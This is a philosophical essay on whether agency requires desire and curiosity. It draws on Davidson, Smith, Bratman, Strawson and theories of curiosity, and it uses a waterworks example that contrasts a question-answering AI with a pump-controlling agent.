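# Does agency require desire and curiosity? Question-answering AI and exploring agents

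## What do agency, desire, curiosity and exploration mean?

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than just have things happen to or within oneself. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what gives a being that capacity, and much of the argument is about whether a being must desire something for anything it does to count as an action. AI systems have added some difficult cases, including systems that only return information when a person asks and others that pursue goals and investigate their surroundings along the way.

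Suppose an engineer at a waterworks sends the same request to two AI systems: "Pump 4 keeps losing pressure. Please deal with it." The first is a question-answering system, which only returns information on request. It sends back a page listing the usual causes of pressure loss in that pump model and the repair for each, then stops. The second can operate the valves and the motor. It shuts the outlet and reads the gauge, then runs the motor at half speed and reads the gauge again. It finds that air gets in whenever the intake valve is only partly open, so it adjusts the valve and repeats the tests until the pressure holds.

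Most people would sooner call the second system an agent, but it differs from the first in several ways. It changes the pump, keeps going until a certain condition holds, and gathers facts that nobody had before. It is much less clear whether it also wants the pump to work or is curious about the fault, partly because each of these words has more than one meaning.

### Three grades of agency

In a very broad sense, agency is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that any two things in causal contact can be said to act on each other. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), similarly objects that defining agency as the capacity to make things happen is too broad, because the sun causes sunburn and vinegar curdles milk. A useful definition has to separate what something does from what merely happens, and philosophers disagree about where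 to draw that line.

The lowest form of agency is minimal agency, in which a system regulates its own behaviour towards some goal or norm without needing beliefs or reasons. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for it. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively drive its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own. A gas in a container fails the first condition because the container sets its boundary. A kitten warmed by its mother is a distinct individual and benefits from the warmth, but it fails the second because the mother drives the interaction. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but fail the third because no norm regulates them. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions because it builds its own membrane, changes the rotation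 of its flagella (the filaments that propel it), and keeps itself alive by doing so.

Sources disagree about whether any machine could pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the account as ruling out present artificial systems, because they do not maintain themselves by metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues are somewhat more permissive, saying that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. But they require the norm to arise from the system's own organisation, which rules out the pump controller, because its norm came from an engineer. They also quote a much broader definition from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, on which anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it is an agent. A thermostat meets this definition. The looser wording of minimal agency given above requires regulation towards a goal but leaves open where the goal came from. That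 seems the better starting point for a question about machines, because the stricter wording would largely settle the question by definition.

Intentional action, the next grade, is action done for a reason. On the usual account, the reason consists of something the agent aims at and something it believes. Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) founded the modern philosophy of action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that, for her, an action is intentional when a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it. If we ask why a man is moving his arm up and down, the answer may be that he is pumping water, and he may be doing that to refill the house supply. The question does not apply if he did not know that he was moving his arm, or found out only by noticing it. Donald Davidson later argued that reasons of this kind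 also cause the action. An agent can also do something unintended by acting intentionally. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both things, but intended only to turn on the light.

It is unclear whether animals belong at this grade. A cat pouncing on a mouse is clearly doing something, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that it may not be acting intentionally if that takes practical reasoning or justification. Ferrero therefore allows two readings of "intentional". The weak reading requires only purposive behaviour, perhaps with a mental representation of the goal, and the cat may well qualify. The strong reading adds planning, self-knowledge and a readiness to give reasons, and applies to human beings.

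Those demands characterize the highest grade of agency, the reflective agency of persons. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. The teaching note *What is Peculiarly Characteristic of Humans* gives the example of a dog that wants a biscuit. The dog can be torn between the biscuit and staying outside, but a human can want not to want the biscuit. Ferrero adds a social difference. A dog that chases you may have reasons, but it would be pointless to ask for them. If a person chases you, you may demand a justification, and the person ought to stop if there is none.

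In living things, the grades of agency seem to rise in order from simple to complex. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces them from self-sustaining protocells to human autonomy. Philosophers have more often started with human intentional action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that using it as the model makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

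The starting point also affects whether a machine counts as an agent. On Ferrero's comparison, an account built on self-maintenance readily counts simple organisms as agents but might exclude robots, while an account built on psychological causes can include a machine that does nothing to maintain itself, provided that its inner states are complex enough. Tomczyk finds a similar split in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), where the approach that starts from self-maintaining systems can show that groups and people coupled to machines are autonomous agents, but the approach that starts from intentions cannot. So a machine could conceivably act for reasons while failing the strict test of self-maintenance that a bacterium passes.

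### Desire, thin and thick

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup. She also finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, she keeps thinking about it, and having tea seems to her a good idea. A desire in the thin sense is any internal state that sets a target and helps bring about behaviour that reaches it, such as the state that leads Nora to make tea. Desire in the thick sense also involves feeling, caring or finding something good.

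Philosophers often use "desire" in something close to the thin sense. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, describes a fairly technical use of the word for any motivating mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be ready to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The theory includes belief because one that simply equated desires with tendencies would imply that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. The thin sense avoids this without referring to beliefs, because it requires a target, and nothing in her compares her speech with a stutter and corrects it when it comes out fluent.

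Psychologists can test whether an action is aimed at a goal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food less appealing, for instance by letting the rats eat their fill. Some rats stop pressing, but rats with very long training continue, which suggests that the sight of the lever and the cage now triggers the movement and the food no longer guides it. The two groups could look exactly alike to someone watching before this step.

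Theorists who favour a thicker notion of desire disagree about what to add. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) name two dominant conceptions, desires as motivational states and desires as positive evaluations. Others put pleasure at the centre. Galen Strawson thinks that beings who could never act would still have desires if they took pleasure in some things and displeasure in others. The evaluative view has difficulty with animals because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

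Desires in the thin sense share a direction of fit. In Anscombe's illustration, retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper goes round with a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in the basket. The two lists may end up identical, but if list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list and the shopper corrects the basket. Anscombe used this to contrast practical thought with observation, and philosophers now apply it to belief and desire: a belief should match the world, while to have a desire is to aim to make the world match it. In the waterworks, the wording of a stored line such as "pressure: 6 bar" doesn't show whether it is a record or a target. When the gauge reads 5, the controller overwrites the line if it is a record and opens a valve if it is a target.

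Philosophers disagree about what the metaphor literally means. Some explain it by what ought to conform to what, others by what tends to cause what. The causal version is easier to apply to a machine because we don't first have to decide whether any "ought" applies to it.

A desire is intrinsic if its object is wanted at least partly for its own sake, and merely instrumental if its object is wanted only as a means. Someone can want the same thing both for itself and as a means. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If the pump controller wants anything, even in a thin sense, it wants the half-speed test only as a means. If a working pump had no target, nothing in the system would favour running the test.

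### Curiosity and exploration

Curiosity is a motive to find something out for its own sake, not only because the answer is useful for another goal. Exploration is behaviour that yields new information about the surroundings, whatever causes that behaviour. Either can occur without the other. The pump controller explores with no sign of curiosity, while a patient confined to bed may be curious about what the builders next door are doing but have no way to find out.

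Researchers do not always distinguish curiosity from exploration. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work in the 1950s began the experimental study of curiosity, did distinguish them. He treated curiosity as the motivation underlying exploratory behaviour, as *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* (2026) recounts. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* (2025) defines curiosity broadly as the pursuit of information, which could equally describe the motive or the behaviour. Researchers also disagree about which motives count as curiosity. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024) includes an instrumental kind, the urge to seek information that will soon bring a reward, whereas *Metacognition of curiosity* reserves the word for a desire for information with no immediate tangible benefit. The narrower definition is preferable when discussing machines,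 because under the wider one any system that looks things up to finish a job comes close to being curious by definition.

The usual evidence for curiosity in animals is exploration that continues when there is nothing else to gain. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026) starts from the observation that humans and many other animals explore spontaneously, not necessarily to find food or mates. This evidence is decent but indirect, since Berlyne already recognised that animals also explore out of boredom, looking for novelty without trying to answer a particular question.

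### States, rewards and policies

Engineers describe a learning system with four terms. A state is the situation at a given moment, such as the pressure, motor speed and valve positions. An action is something the system can do, such as closing the outlet. A reward is a number that scores what happened, for example 1 when the pressure holds and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

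In supervised learning, trainers show a system inputs with their correct outputs, and the system learns to produce the correct output from the input. For example, a system could learn to diagnose pumps from ten thousand old maintenance reports, each labeled with the right diagnosis. Its guesses have no effect on which report comes next. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action. The system acts, receives a reward, and learns to collect more reward over time. Its actions determine what data it gets, so a system that never tries the intake valve never learns what the valve does. Some exploration is therefore part of the method. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two ways of choosing an action. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on past rewards, and looks it up. A model-based learner uses an internal model of how states follow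 one another to search for the path with the best estimated outcome.

A reward is a number that designers use to change the policy, and after training the policy can run without it, so the reward should not simply be equated with a desire. Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire does link the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, even in a creature that can neither move nor feel. On that view, a machine might have desires while it trains and, apparently, lose them once it stops learning. Designers compute an intrinsic reward from the system's own learning or surprise instead of from success at an outside task. The word "intrinsic" describes where the number comes from and does not establish that the system wants to know anything for its own sake.

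A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes a language agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that its outputs have effects and it receives the results. The loop is run by an ordinary program called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of events so far, and the model replies with text that may include a command such as "read gauge 4". The scaffold carries out the command, adds the reading to the record and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. Both systems at the waterworks could therefore contain the same model with the same training. If only the second is an agent, the difference might lie in the loop, and we can then ask whether the target belongs to the model, the scaffold or the engineer's written request.

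### Four claims in one question

"Does agency require desire and curiosity?" runs together claims that can fail separately.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Agency requires desire in the thin sense | Something that acts although no internal state sets a target for its behaviour |
| Agency requires desire in the thick sense | Something that acts but does not feel, care or find anything good |
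| Agency requires exploration | Something that acts on what it already has and never gathers new information |
| Agency requires curiosity | Something that acts and seeks information only as a means, or not at all |

Thick desire includes thin desire and adds to it, so anything that acts without thin desire is a counterexample to both claims about desire. Exploration and curiosity are not linked in this way, because each can occur without the other.

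Each answer may also depend on the grade of agency. If a bacterium feels nothing, then minimal agency does not require desire in the thick sense, but the agency of persons still might. Frankfurt's persons care which of their motives move them, and caring is part of what makes a desire thick. Minimal agency does not require curiosity either, since a bacterium has no questions it wants settled, but a being that reflects on its reasons arguably must sometimes want to know whether they are good.

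The word "require" is also ambiguous, because exploration could be necessary for becoming a certain kind of agent without being part of what that agent does afterwards. A reinforcement learner, for example, may have to explore to learn its policy but not to carry it out.

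## Does acting require a desire?

The usual argument that acting requires a desire comes from a 1963 paper by Davidson, the first in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers of the time, influenced by the later Wittgenstein, held that giving someone's reason for an action puts the action in a new light and has nothing to do with causes. Davidson thought that a reason both puts the action in a new light and causes it, and that a desire, or something like one, is always part of the cause.

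### Davidson's desire-belief account

On Davidson's account, anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that what they are doing is an action of that kind. Davidson called this pair the primary reason and argued that it causes the action. For example, a man might saw a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that sawing it in half will help. Neither the desire nor the belief alone would give him a reason to saw it.

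Davidson used "pro attitude" broadly, to include urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions as well as desires. He did not require the agent to think well of the action. He wrote that a man could have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never believe it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

Davidson's argument that reasons are causes starts from the fact that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In the days of hand signals, a driver at a junction might know that he ought to signal and raise his arm, but do so to wave to a friend on the pavement. If he had both reasons, something must make one of them the reason he raised his arm. Davidson said it was the one that caused the movement, and challenged his opponents to explain what else "because" could mean when we say that he raised his arm because of that reason.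 Few philosophers now think they succeeded, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes non-causal theories as widely rejected, largely because of this argument.

The causal account has a problem, though, which Davidson himself did much to expose. A desire and a belief can cause the behaviour they favour without making it intentional. A climber, for example, is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also happen outside the body. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to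 death.

David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the course that the agent had reasoned out, from trigger to bullet to wound. That may deal with the pigs, although Davidson was not sure it did. It helps less with the climber, whose grip loosens just as he had imagined. Adding that the climber must first come to want to loosen his hold does not help either, because that want could also unnerve him. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Some later causal theorists, including John Bishop, have required the attitudes to keep guiding the movement while it happens. This seems the most promising repair, because a climber who was letting go on purpose could slow down or stop if the other man found a foothold, while one whose nerve had failed could not.

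A suitable desire and belief may also fail to produce an action. Davidson pointed out that a person can want something and believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, yet fail to put the two together. This leaves open whether a person can act without the desire.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Michael Smith gave the best-known argument that acting requires a desire. He defends the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation* (2009), Smith restates the version he first argued for in 1987. A motivating reason explains what a person does, whether or not it justifies it. On Smith's account, a motivating reason to φ consists of a desire to ψ and a belief that by φ-ing one would ψ, where φ and ψ stand for actions. If a man saws a piano in half to get it out of the window,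 φ is sawing it in half and ψ is getting it out of the window.

Smith starts from direction of fit and replaces the metaphor with a difference in how beliefs and desires behave. Suppose you believe that the kitchen window is shut, and then see that it is open. Your belief tends to disappear. If you want the window shut and see that it is open, the want tends to stay, and it disposes you to get up and shut the window. Smith then argues as follows:

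1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire something.

Most of the controversy concerns whether a belief could also be a state that the world must fit. Smith argues that this makes no sense, because such a state would have to both vanish and persist when the person saw that things were otherwise. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that what a person believes can differ from what the belief disposes them to do. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up that belief if they found a decisive reason to think it false. But the belief disposes them to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong, so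 it does not have to both vanish and persist.

Smith's second defence is that depression can take away a person's motivation while leaving their moral outlook intact, so the belief and the motivation must be separate. Bromwich objects that Smith asserts this without evidence, and cites clinical studies in which depressed people also think less accurately about themselves and their future. The objection is fair, but it does not show that a depressed person who says "I ought to ring my mother" has stopped believing it.

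Bromwich's own view is that every belief disposes its owner to act as if it were true. Her example is Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered but shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew. We doubt that Margot believes it, and Bromwich concludes that dispositions to act are part of believing. But Bromwich has to add that Margot has no desire to be dishonest. A Humean can reply that the example therefore still depends on desire, because what people do with a belief about turtles depends on whether they want to inform or mislead.

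Smith's definitions also have weaknesses. Alex Gregory pointed out that "perceives" is ambiguous. If perceiving that the window is open means coming to believe it, Smith has used belief to define belief. If it means only that the window looks open, the definition is false, since a stick in water looks bent but people still believe it is straight. David Sobel and David Copp described a basketball fan who stops wanting his team to win as soon as it falls behind. His desire behaves as Smith says a belief should, but it is still a desire. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) extends the criticism to any defence of the theory based on desires having a feature, such as direction of fit, that beliefs must lack. These objections weaken the claim that no belief could function as a desire. They do much less to show that people can act without any goal, and the fan had one while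 he was cheering.

### Reasons and intentions in place of desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that a desire accompanies intentional action but denies that the desire always explains it. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us, but others result from thinking. If a woman books a dental appointment because she sees that she will otherwise be in pain next month, we can say that she wants to avoid the pain. On Nagel's view, we can say this simply because she recognised a reason and it motivated her, so the desire cannot be what motivated her.

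Smith can accept most of this, because his thesis is about what a motivating reason consists of, not where the desire came from. He even allows that a belief about what one would want if fully rational can produce a new desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, thinks this concedes too much. If reasoning from beliefs alone could create desires, he argues, reason would be far more than what Hume called "the slave of the passions". He therefore defends a stronger theory, on which action requires a desire and reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from an existing desire. On his view, the woman already wanted not to suffer, and her desire grew stronger when she vividly imagined the pain.

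Sinhababu also offers independent signs of desire. A desire brings pleasure when its satisfaction seems more likely and displeasure when it seems less likely, so we might look for the woman's relief when the dentist finds her a slot. But a desire of Nagel's sort, produced by her reasoning, would presumably bring the same relief. To decide between the two accounts, we would need evidence of what she wanted before she started thinking, and a Humean can nearly always suppose some general aversion to pain. That is very plausible in this example, but whether there was a prior desire is harder to judge when someone acts on a principle that conflicts with everything they previously seemed to want.

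T. M. Scanlon explains action by what a person sees as a reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he discusses a character invented by Warren Quinn, a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he does not want to hear anything and sees nothing good in having radios on. The urge disposes him to act, but Scanlon thinks it does nothing to make his behaviour reasonable. On Scanlon's account, an ordinary desire keeps directing a person's attention to considerations that seem to count in favour of something, and those considerations explain the action. He adds that people can set a desire aside when making a decision. For example, a member of a hiring panel may badly want a friend to get the job and still treat that want as irrelevant to the choice.

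A follower of Davidson can accept that the man with the radios acts for a reason, though a poor one. Davidson said that every such explanation justifies an action only in a "somewhat anaemic" sense, and his paint drinker is a similar case. Sinhababu treats the pull on attention as a normal effect of desire. If that is right, Scanlon has mistaken an effect of desire for a substitute. Sinhababu also argues that Humeans can explain deliberation like the hiring panel's more simply than Scanlon can. They might say that the panel member has another, stronger desire to be fair.

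This exchange rests on a disagreement about why people who share a judgement can act differently. Suppose two members of the panel agree that fairness counts against the friend, but only one votes against the friend. The Humean infers that the two members want different things. Scanlon can say that the other member is being irrational, since a rational person is moved by what they take to be a reason. Both explanations fit the case, and I doubt that more cases of this kind would show which is right.

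Nagel and Scanlon reduce the role of desire, whereas Michael Bratman's challenge adds another state, intention. In 1963 Davidson had treated "with the intention of" as a way of giving someone's reason, and denied that it names any state of the person. He later changed his mind, partly because someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never start. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that intentions are a distinct kind of attitude that neither desires nor beliefs can replace. Suppose you could stop at either of two bookshops on the way home, and both appeal to you equally. Your desires don't settle which one you will visit. Once you intend to go to one, you stop weighing the options, work out which road to take, and rule out plans that would make you miss it. You also keep the intention unless something important changes, whereas you can have a desire alongside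 a stronger desire for the opposite.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now agree that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs. Sinhababu disagrees. He argues that action requires no state of will or intention beyond desire and belief, and that a theory that explains action with two kinds of state is better than one that needs three. But the simpler theory is better only if two kinds of state can explain action, and the bookshop case makes that doubtful for creatures that plan. A safer Humean reply is that Bratman's intentions do not remove the need for desire. An intention to visit a bookshop sets a target and helps bring about behaviour that reaches it, so it is itself a desire in the thin sense.

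### Is the thesis true but empty?

That last reply may seem too easy. Hopes and wishes raise a similar difficulty for Smith, since they also seem to be states that the world should fit, and he answers it by borrowing Davidson's broad term "pro attitude". According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he has to be careful, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves a desire by definition.

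Even thin desire requires an internal state that sets a target. A sneeze has an internal cause but does not depend on such a state, and neither does the habitual lever-pressing of an overtrained rat. Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe have held that full-blown action can also lack a target, because an agent may start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent. If they are right, the thesis that acting requires a desire is false even in the thin sense, so it is not empty. Their critics reply that this leaves the agent's control over the action unexplained.

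Appealing to thin desire, however, does little to answer Nagel. He already grants that the woman who rings the dentist has a desire, and calling it thin does not settle whether it came from an earlier desire or from recognising a reason. Sinhababu does take a position on that question, which makes his theory easier to refute. His theory also requires more than a thin desire, since he holds that desire necessarily causes pleasure and displeasure in the right circumstances. On his account, a machine that felt neither would have no desires and so could not act, however reliably it pursued its targets.

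### Organisms that do not represent their goals

Everyone in the debate so far has had human beings in mind. A bacterium is a harder case for anyone who thinks that all agency requires a desire. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) count it as an agent without supposing that it represents any goal. They say only that it has an intrinsic goal "to be", meaning that what it does serves its continued existence.

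Whether a bacterium such as *E. coli* has a desire in the thin sense depends on what counts as setting a target. *E. coli* swims fairly straight while the concentration of food is rising, and tumbles into a new direction more often when it falls. It can compare the two because chemical changes in its receptors record the concentration from a few seconds earlier. That record only represents the past, and no separate part of the cell represents food or survival as a goal. If a thin desire must be a distinct state, like the setting on a thermostat's dial, then the bacterium acts without one, with the odd result that a thermostat has a better claim to a desire than a bacterium does. If the organisation of the whole cell can set the target, then the bacterium does have a thin desire, but calling it a desire adds little to saying that the bacterium regulates itself.

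Davidson's followers don't have to deny any of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can limit their theory to intentional action and allow for simpler kinds of agency. That seems sensible, but it means that "action requires a belief and a desire" is no longer a claim about agency in general.

Between bacteria and people there are many animals whose behaviour fits more than one description. Kim Sterelny argues that drives can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires can. When an antelope walks to a waterhole, we could say that it wants water and believes there is water ahead. We could also say that its body is short of water, which makes it thirsty, and that thirst makes it follow a familiar path until drinking ends the thirst. On the second description, the antelope doesn't have to represent water as a goal or do anything like reasoning from that goal and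 a belief. A drive of this kind is still a desire in the thin sense, because it sets a level for the body to return to. The antelope would give better evidence of a representational desire if, before it was thirsty, it gave up good grazing to be near water the next day.

Some philosophers say something similar about people. A driver changing gear or a jazz musician improvising responds skillfully to each moment without deliberating, and Hubert Dreyfus and others argue that appeals to inner representations of goals only make this skill harder to explain. Defenders of the standard theory answer that the theory never required conscious deliberation, and that skilled movements usually serve some longer-term aim, such as the musician's aim of playing a concert. This reply is less convincing for absent-mindedly drumming on a table, which seems to serve no such aim. But philosophers who want to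 remove representations from all agency have trouble explaining planning, since it is hard to see how anyone could arrange next summer's holiday without representing it.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson considered the converse question, whether a creature could have desires without agency. In *Mental Reality* (1994) he imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings who are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions. They hope for sun and are disappointed by rain. But they cannot behave in any way, and they are not even disposed to try. If Strawson's description makes sense, desire is not enough for agency.

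It also counts against the usual view of desire as a motivational state. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this view the main dogma on the subject and say that philosophers rarely defend it in detail. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, supports Strawson with examples of people who want things to have gone differently in the past, or want the sun to shine on some remote future date. Milligan thinks our concern for other people can make such wants serious rather than idle. Suppose your closest friend has staked a career on a theory about a substance on a distant planet. You want your friend to be right, so you want the substance to be what the theory says it is, even though you can do nothing about it and may have no interest in planets.

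The obvious answer for those who define desire as a disposition to act is that a disposition can exist without its trigger. If you want your friend's theory to be true, you would press a button if you came to believe that doing so would make it true. Your desire is that disposition, which you have even if you never form the belief. Likewise, a paralysed person can be disposed to do things that they cannot do.

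Strawson and Milligan reply by limiting what may count as a trigger. Strawson rules out any change that would turn the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would already be disposed to applaud at the opera, since it might do so if someone arranged it into a person. Milligan also rules out changes in what a person finds desirable and in which acts they think would help. Gandhi would perhaps have killed people if he had come to think killing desirable, but that does not mean he had a murderous disposition.

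The Gandhi example supports the first half of Milligan's rule better than the second. Suppose a thirsty traveller does not know about a well behind a wall, and goes straight to it when someone tells her. Most of us would say that her thirst disposed her to do this all along and she lacked only the information. Milligan would have to say that she was disposed to acquire a disposition, which some of Strawson's commentators regard as a quibble. Smith's account of desire depends on what people would do given suitable beliefs about means, so to exclude those beliefs, as Milligan's rule does, is close to assuming that Smith is wrong.

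Strawson's own restriction is more reasonable, and it is the one that matters for the Weather Watchers. They could act only if we gave them bodies capable of action. A dispositionalist can say that they are like people paralysed from birth, with dispositions their bodies never let them use. But then they have desires and still cannot act, so desire is not enough for agency. Or the dispositionalist can deny that they have desires and say that rain merely feels bad to them. This keeps the link between desire and action but gives a rather strained account of their hopes. On the definition of thin desire used here, the second answer is correct, because none of their states helps to bring about behaviour. The Watchers do have the feeling and caring that the thick sense adds, but on either answer they cannot act on them.

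### What each view demands of an agent

These accounts differ on what the controller that repaired the pump would need in order to act. Davidson would require it to have an attitude in favour of steady pressure and a belief that adjusting the valve would help, and the two would have to cause the adjustment in the right way. If the right way is to guide the movement throughout, the controller does well, because it changes what it does as the gauge changes. On Smith's account, a desire for a pressure of 6 bar is a state that survives a reading of 5 and disposes the controller to raise the pressure. The controller could easily meet that requirement, but Smith also requires a belief, and philosophers disagree about what it takes for a machine to have one. Daniel Dennett would attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, whereas Fred Dretske and most other causal theorists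 look for the right kind of internal states. Sinhababu leaves open whether simple bodily actions need a belief, since it seems pointless to say that someone who moves a hand must believe that moving it will move it, but he does require agents to be capable of pleasure.

For Nagel and Scanlon, a rational agent must be able to take something as a reason and be moved by it, and a controller that only closed the gap between two numbers would resemble the man with the radios. Bratman's planners need intentions that last, settle what to do next and rule out conflicting options. A program that keeps a list of steps and revises it only when a test fails would have at least the outline of such intentions, whether or not anything mattered to it. David Velleman holds that human agents need one particular desire, which is to act in accordance with reasons.

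Barandiaran and his colleagues require only that a system have a norm of its own, not any of these attitudes. The controller has no such norm, even if it meets Smith's definition of desire.

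## Is curiosity a desire, and does agency need it?

Velleman holds that human agents must have a desire to act in accordance with reasons, and that this desire is close to a wish to understand what one is doing. If he is right, something like curiosity is part of human agency. How much like curiosity it is depends on what curiosity is. Some philosophers think that to be curious is to want to know the answer to a question. Others think that curiosity is an attitude of its own, a kind of questioning that need not involve any thought of knowing.

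### Curiosity as a desire to know

It sounds contradictory to say that you are curious who won the match but have no wish to know. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, takes this as evidence that curiosity is a desire to know. Curiosity also resembles desire in that it moves people to act, varies in strength, and is rewarding to satisfy.

But people can want to know something without being curious about it. Suppose a woman has bet a friend that the town hall has more than 200 steps. She wants to know the number, but only to win the bet. A man who fears for his memory may want to go on knowing his grandchildren's names, but he isn't curious about them. People also seem able to be curious about something without wanting to know it. Jane Friedman imagines a box whose contents will kill you the moment you know what they are. You might be very curious about what is inside and still say that you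 don't want to know.

Haziza answers all three cases by defining curiosity more narrowly, as a desire to come to know something at least partly for its own sake. Other desires can outweigh it. The woman on the stairs wants the number only as a means, and the grandfather wants to keep knowledge he already has. The person with the box does want to know what is in it, but wants more to stay alive.

The bet is a problem only for the simple claim that every desire to know is curiosity. Someone who thinks curiosity is a separate questioning attitude can say that the woman wants to know the number but lacks that attitude. Once Haziza limits curiosity to the desire to know something "for its own sake", both accounts give the right answer, so we need a different case to choose between them.

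### Curiosity without a concept of knowledge

Friedman and Peter Carruthers defend the questioning account mainly because it can explain curiosity in animals. A desire to know is a desire about one's own state of mind, so it seems to require some way of representing knowledge. A cat that sniffs round a shopping bag appears curious, but it probably has no concept of knowledge. On the questioning account it doesn't need one, because the content of its curiosity is the question of what is in the bag. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, similarly argue that animals can search for information without awareness of their own minds.

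Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, takes a position between the two, agreeing that the content of curiosity is a question but still calling curiosity a desire that only knowledge can satisfy. Hunger is similar, because only nourishment satisfies it, and a pill that just made you feel fed would not. In the same way, a belief that falls short of knowledge does not satisfy curiosity, even if it is true. For example, someone with one ticket in an enormous lottery has excellent grounds for believing that it will lose, but can reasonably stay curious until the draw.

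Haziza doubts that anyone can desire a question. Suppose Ann wants to know what Bob is doing, and also wants to see what he is doing. Both desires concern the same question, but hearing the answer from a friend could satisfy only the first. The content of each desire must therefore include what Ann wants to do about the question, whether to know the answer or to see it.

Haziza points out that we also say a cat wants to see out of the window, and seeing, like knowing, is a state of the cat's mind. If everyday talk shows that cats are curious, it equally shows that they have desires to be in certain mental states. Both sides accept that a curious animal can detect its own ignorance, act to end it, and stop when it has succeeded. Haziza thinks this is enough for a desire to know, even if the animal has no concept of knowledge.

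That reply is convincing if "desire" is meant in its thin sense, because the cat's state then counts as a desire whether it represents knowledge or only a question. The remaining dispute is about how much the cat has to represent.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests that curiosity may represent very little. The paper objects to the questioning account because curiosity fades gradually, whereas a simple question is either answered or not. If a young rat in a new maze were asking what is nearby, the first corner it reached would answer the question, but the rat keeps exploring until the whole maze is familiar. On the motoric theory, a signal of ignorance in the brain triggers urges to approach, sniff and look. Learning is rewarding, and the urges weaken as the signal does. Children later learn that asking questions also brings this reward, for instance when a parent reading a story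 asks what the bear will do next and turns the page. This is the simplest account of curiosity in rats, and perhaps in bees. It less clearly explains why an adult lies awake wondering how the universe began.

### What makes people and animals curious

Philosophers on all sides rely on experiments, many of them from Berlyne's time. In *Natural curiosity*, Jennifer Nagel (2023) recounts two observations from a paper Berlyne published in 1966. Young animals play and explore before they could have learned that doing so leads to food. Animals also investigate new and complex things even when this is dangerous, or when they are hungry or thirsty. Berlyne called such findings "rather embarrassing" for theories that traced all behaviour to bodily needs. He proposed instead that strange or puzzling things arouse conflicting responses, and that exploring them helps to resolve the conflict.

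He thought that only humans are curious in the sense of seeking knowledge, and that other animals seek stimulation that carries information. Jennifer Nagel replies that this view may only reflect his narrow definition of knowledge as information stored as ideas.

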